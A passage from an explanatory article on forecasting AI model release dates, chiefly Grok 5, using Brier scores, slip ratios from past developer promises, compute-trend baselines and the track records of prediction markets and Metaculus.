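| Staged | 24% | 52% |

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple way to grade such forecasts in 1950. If *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't,

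Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident forecast that turns out wrong scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The score for several forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

| Forecast | March, if released | March, if not | June, if released | June, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stretched | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
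| Staged | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 60% and reports 60% can expect a score of 0.24. Rounding up to 100% worsens the expected score to 0.40, because the forecaster expects four in ten such forecasts to fail, and each failure scores a full point.

Telling two sensible methods apart takes many forecasts. If the true chance for March is 24%, the staged forecast's expected score is only 0.02 better than the stretched one's, while luck shifts that difference by about 0.12 each time. A forecaster would need around 150 independent cases like this to be reasonably sure which method was better. Until then, it makes sense to record the average of the two, about 31% for March and 57% for June.

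Scores for March and June also depend on the choice of those two dates. The continuous ranked probability score avoids this by adding up the Brier scores for every possible date, so a forecast that is wrong by a week gets a much smaller penalty than one that is wrong by a year.

### Testing slip ratios on past promises

The forecaster can use the same score to test whether slip ratios would have helped with earlier promises. The forecaster leaves out each promise in turn and estimates its slip from the rest, so that a promise's own result isn't used to predict it. Of the 25 release dates that developers promised between 2023 and 2026, 21 have a usable result. One of these is Meta's promise for Llama 4, which has a ratio of 1.03. Developers kept 11 of the other 20 promises, so the forecast for Llama 4 is a 55% chance of arriving on time. Llama 4 was late, so the forecast scores 0.55², or 0.30.

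Repeating this for all 21 promises gives the following averages. The last two rows use the ratios that matter for Grok 5.

| Question | Face value | Ratios from all other promises | Ratios from Musk for Musk, and from the rest for the rest | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released by the announced date? | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Released within 1.53 times the announced time? | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
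| Released within 2.52 times the announced time? | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Slip ratios clearly beat the announced date on the first question, but always forecasting 50% would have done slightly better. Ratios are more useful for somewhat later dates, mainly because they separate Musk from other developers. The others met eleven of their twelve promises within 1.53 times the announced time, while Musk met four of his nine.

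The sample is small, and one speaker dominates it. For Musk's nine promises alone, forecasts based on his own record score 0.31 and 0.28 on the last two questions, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time. His record is good evidence against a forecast of 100% for Grok 5, but it can't show that 38% is a better forecast than 50%.

The test is also too easy in two ways. It leaves out the four promises without a usable ratio, all of which were late, so developers look more punctual than they were. It also uses results from 2026 to predict a promise from 2024, which relies on information nobody had at the time. The staged method can't be tested this way, because nobody wrote down gate probabilities for these models in advance, and anyone choosing them now would know how each case ended.

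### Baselines that ignore announcements

A forecast built on an announcement should do better than one that ignores it. The simplest alternative uses only the time since the last comparable event. The physicist J. Richard Gott argued in 1993 that, if nothing marks out the present moment, a wait that has lasted *t* days has a chance of ending within the next *s* days of

*s* / (*t* + *s*)

On 7 December 2026, 516 days had passed since the release of Grok 4. The rule gives Grok 5 an 18% chance of release by the end of March and 28% by the end of June. The stretched and staged forecasts are both higher, so using either means taking Musk's remark as evidence of an earlier release. That seems right, since a company that expected another year of work would have little reason to mention two or three months. But after two missed dates for the same model, the remark shouldn't raise the forecast much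 further.

Forecasters can also extend the trend in training compute. Epoch AI puts its growth since 2020 at about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, and lists Grok 4 as the largest known run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If Grok 5 has 6 trillion active parameters and trains on 42 trillion tokens, it needs about three times as much. Starting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the trend reaches that size in

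ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68 years

or mid-March 2026. That is within the quarter that xAI had announced for Grok 5, so ignoring Musk and following the trend would have produced the same mistake.

Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how many models will exceed a given amount of training compute, a number that doesn't depend on any one company's schedule. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. It counts each new training run once, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built from it count as one. The projection first estimates the largest run in each year from spending, chip performance and training time. It then assumes that the compute of other models, relative to the largest run, is distributed as it has been since 2010.

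Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81, compared with two in April 2025. If the number of models grew steadily between Epoch AI's projections for 2027 and 2030, it would reach about 118 by the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range.

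That agreement is weaker than it looks because both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's list of notable models, and Kumar and Manning took the 40% share from Dean's work, where it was probably too high. A smaller share for released models would lower the count.

Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 also points to a lower count. If a leading developer trained most of its models of the year with less than 10^26 FLOP, a company can stay at the frontier without adding to the count. The conservative figure of 10 now looks closer to the true count than 30 does. But this is only one company's disclosure, and Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nobody outside the companies will be able to make the count on 1 January 2027, so even a forecast with a clear number and date may be impossible to score.

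### How markets and forecasting sites did on release dates

Prediction markets did well on GPT-5 in the last few days before its release. Digital Moneybox's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* reported that Polymarket gave a 75% chance of release by Sunday, 10 August 2025. OpenAI released the model on the 7th, so the forecast scores 0.06. By then, Altman had been dropping hints and the press had published leaks. Some traders suspected that insiders had made large purchases from new accounts. Insider buying would make the price more accurate, but the price would then be little evidence of how well the public can forecast.

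Traders were right to doubt the first release dates for Grok 5. PolymarketScan's *Grok 5 released by...?* shows a price of 6% for release by 31 March 2026, recorded while the contract for the end of 2025 was still trading. At that time, xAI was promising the model for the first quarter of 2026. The model was not released by the end of that quarter, so the market's forecast has a squared error of 0.004, compared with 1 for xAI's promise if it is treated as a 100% forecast.

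By June 2026 the two markets were giving very different impressions.

| Market and question | Price on 3 June 2026 | Result by 7 December | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, by 30 June | 6% | Not released | 0.004 |
| Kalshi, before July | 14% | Not released | 0.02 |
| Kalshi, before October | 83% | Not released | 0.69 |
| Kalshi, before 2027 | 87% | Still open | 0.76 if not released |

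Kalshi's prices implied a 69% chance that Grok 5 would arrive between July and September, and only a 4% chance for the following three months. No announcement justified such a peak. The most likely explanation is that hardly anyone was trading, since the four Kalshi contracts had attracted just $10,015 in total. The Information reported that bets on one OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. Prices in a market as small as the Grok 5 one may reflect the opinions of a few people, so they deserve little weight.

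Metaculus pools forecasts from its users, who stake no money. H559's *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) attracted about 1,200 forecasters, and their final median was 14 August 2025, one week after the actual date. The final median for lbiii's *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024) was 12 August. Both medians date from late in the forecasting period, when Altman had already said "summer". Over the whole life of H559's question, which opened in March 2023, the crowd's baseline score was 7.0. Spreading the probability evenly over all the allowed dates would have scored zero.

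The final forecast also wrongly put a quarter of its probability before 30 July, although that date had passed without an announcement. Some people had evidently stopped updating their forecasts. Anyone using the median of such a forecast should first exclude the dates that have already passed, which moves the median later.

Forecasters can also be too pessimistic, as they were about GPT-6. In October 2025 the median answer to exmateriae's *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (2025) was 9 March 2027, with a lower quartile of 26 September 2026. The median later moved to 27 May 2027, according to the related forecasts that Metaculus shows beside H559's question. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, about six months before the first median and nearly nine before the second. Only 16 or 17 people had answered, and OpenAI had not yet given them a date to start from. A forecaster who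 pushed every AI date back because of Musk's record would have made the same mistake.

### Forecasts of scores and forecasts of dates

The best-known gradings of AI forecasts for 2025 mostly assess predictions of how well models would do on a fixed day. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted results for the end of that year. The next table adds a rough conversion into dates, assuming scores rose steadily from the start of January.

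| Benchmark | Score at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Actual | When the forecast score was reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Mid-December |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Not in 2025 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Late July |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Late September |
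| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | Late December |

The median forecast was almost exactly right twice. But an error of 20 percentage points on Cybench equals about five months of progress, and an error of 13 points on OSWorld equals about three. A forecast can be close on the score but far off on the date, especially when progress is slow.

Benchmark scores are also easier to forecast than releases. Any developer can set the best score on a benchmark, and it can only go up, while a release date depends on one company's decision. The survey had three resolved questions that also depended on one company's decision, about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised all three. Their average Brier score is 0.26, about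 the same as always answering 50%. Three questions are too few to prove much, but the contrast with the benchmark forecasts is in the expected direction.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the group's own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A task that proceeds at 65% of its planned speed takes 1 / 0.65 times as long, which is a slip ratio of 1.54. The 65% is an average across measures that varied widely, so the ratio is not suited to forecasting a particular model's release. OpenAI's revenue, for instance, was slightly ahead of the scenario, while the best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5% instead of the predicted 85%.

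The group was least sure about the size of the largest training run. Its best guess in early 2026 was that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, but it called its uncertainty extremely wide.

### The missing measurements

This uncertainty arises because developers have mostly stopped publishing the necessary figures. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI abilities but instead audited the evidence for 62 systems up to 12 August 2026. Training compute is missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those from 2026, but for none of the 35 open-weight systems.

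Many forecasts connect compute with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long skilled people take. This requires both figures for the same model. Costa found both for only seven systems, because the open-weight systems have no time horizon and most of the closed ones have no compute figure.

A forecaster also cannot assume that the missing figures resemble the published ones, because whether a developer discloses compute depends on the company and the year, and probably on how the number would look. Anthropic's December statement, which came after the audit, fills few of the gaps because it gives an upper limit for "most" models without saying which.

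Revising a test can also change the rate of progress it measures. METR revised its time-horizon measurements, and Costa compared seven models measured under both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the new results rose 1.206 times as fast as the old ones, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling time of seven months under the old version would therefore be 5.8 months under the new one. Over four doublings, the difference is almost five months for the same models.

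Different forecasts can also share the same errors. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, so several trend lines that agree may all depend on one set of tasks. Costa selected the systems for this analysis and did not try to list them all, so the percentages may not hold for all models. The gaps in the data are, if anything, worse for release dates. Without the date pretraining ended, nobody can tell whether a late model was slow to train or was finished months before its release.

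### Evidence that should change the forecast

A confirmed end to pretraining would change the Grok 5 forecast most. If xAI announced by the end of December that the base model was finished and good enough to use, Grok 5 would have passed the first gate, and the staged forecast would rise from 24% to 48% for March and from 52% to 82% for June. Grok 3 was released about six weeks after Musk said its pretraining was complete. According to IANS, Musk disclosed the base model for Grok 4.5 in late May 2026, and the public got Grok 4.5 around 12 July, six or seven weeks later. If Grok 5 is still in pretraining in mid-February, xAI would have to work faster than it did on either model to release it by the end of March.

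A limited test release would also be good evidence, though Grok 4.8 shows that testing can drag on. To work out how far it should move a forecast, the forecaster compares how often such tests happen before timely releases and before late ones:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the model will be on time / chance of the evidence if it won't)

Suppose, as a guess, that 80% of models released by a deadline are in outside testing ten weeks earlier, compared with 20% of those that miss it. The staged forecast of 24% has odds of 0.24 to 0.76. News of a test by mid-January would multiply those odds by four and raise the probability to 56%. If there were no test by then, the probability would fall to about 7%, but this evidence is easy to overlook because nobody reports the absence of a test.

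A securities filing that named Grok 5 and gave a date would deserve more weight than a post. Even if it didn't mention the model, a new filing that committed much more of Colossus 2 to Anthropic or other customers should lower the chance of an early release, because xAI would have fewer chips for its own run.

News about rivals affects the second gate, RL. 新智元 reported that output attributed to an unreleased Claude Opus 5.6 was circulating online in early December, though Anthropic had not confirmed the model. If its release lowered xAI's chance of passing the RL gate from 50% to 40%, the staged forecast would drop to 19% for March and 45% for June. Another date from Musk should affect the forecast less than any of this, unless he also says which stage of the work is complete.

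Each change should go on record with its date, and the final score should cover the whole period. Suppose a forecaster says 24% for 39 days, raises it to 56% on 15 January, and keeps it there for the 75 days until the end of March. If Grok 5 isn't out by then, the score is

(39 × 0.24² + 75 × 0.56²) / 114 = 0.23

Grading only the last forecast would give 0.31, and grading only the first would give 0.06. Weighting by days also removes the advantage of waiting until the night before a launch to make a confident prediction.
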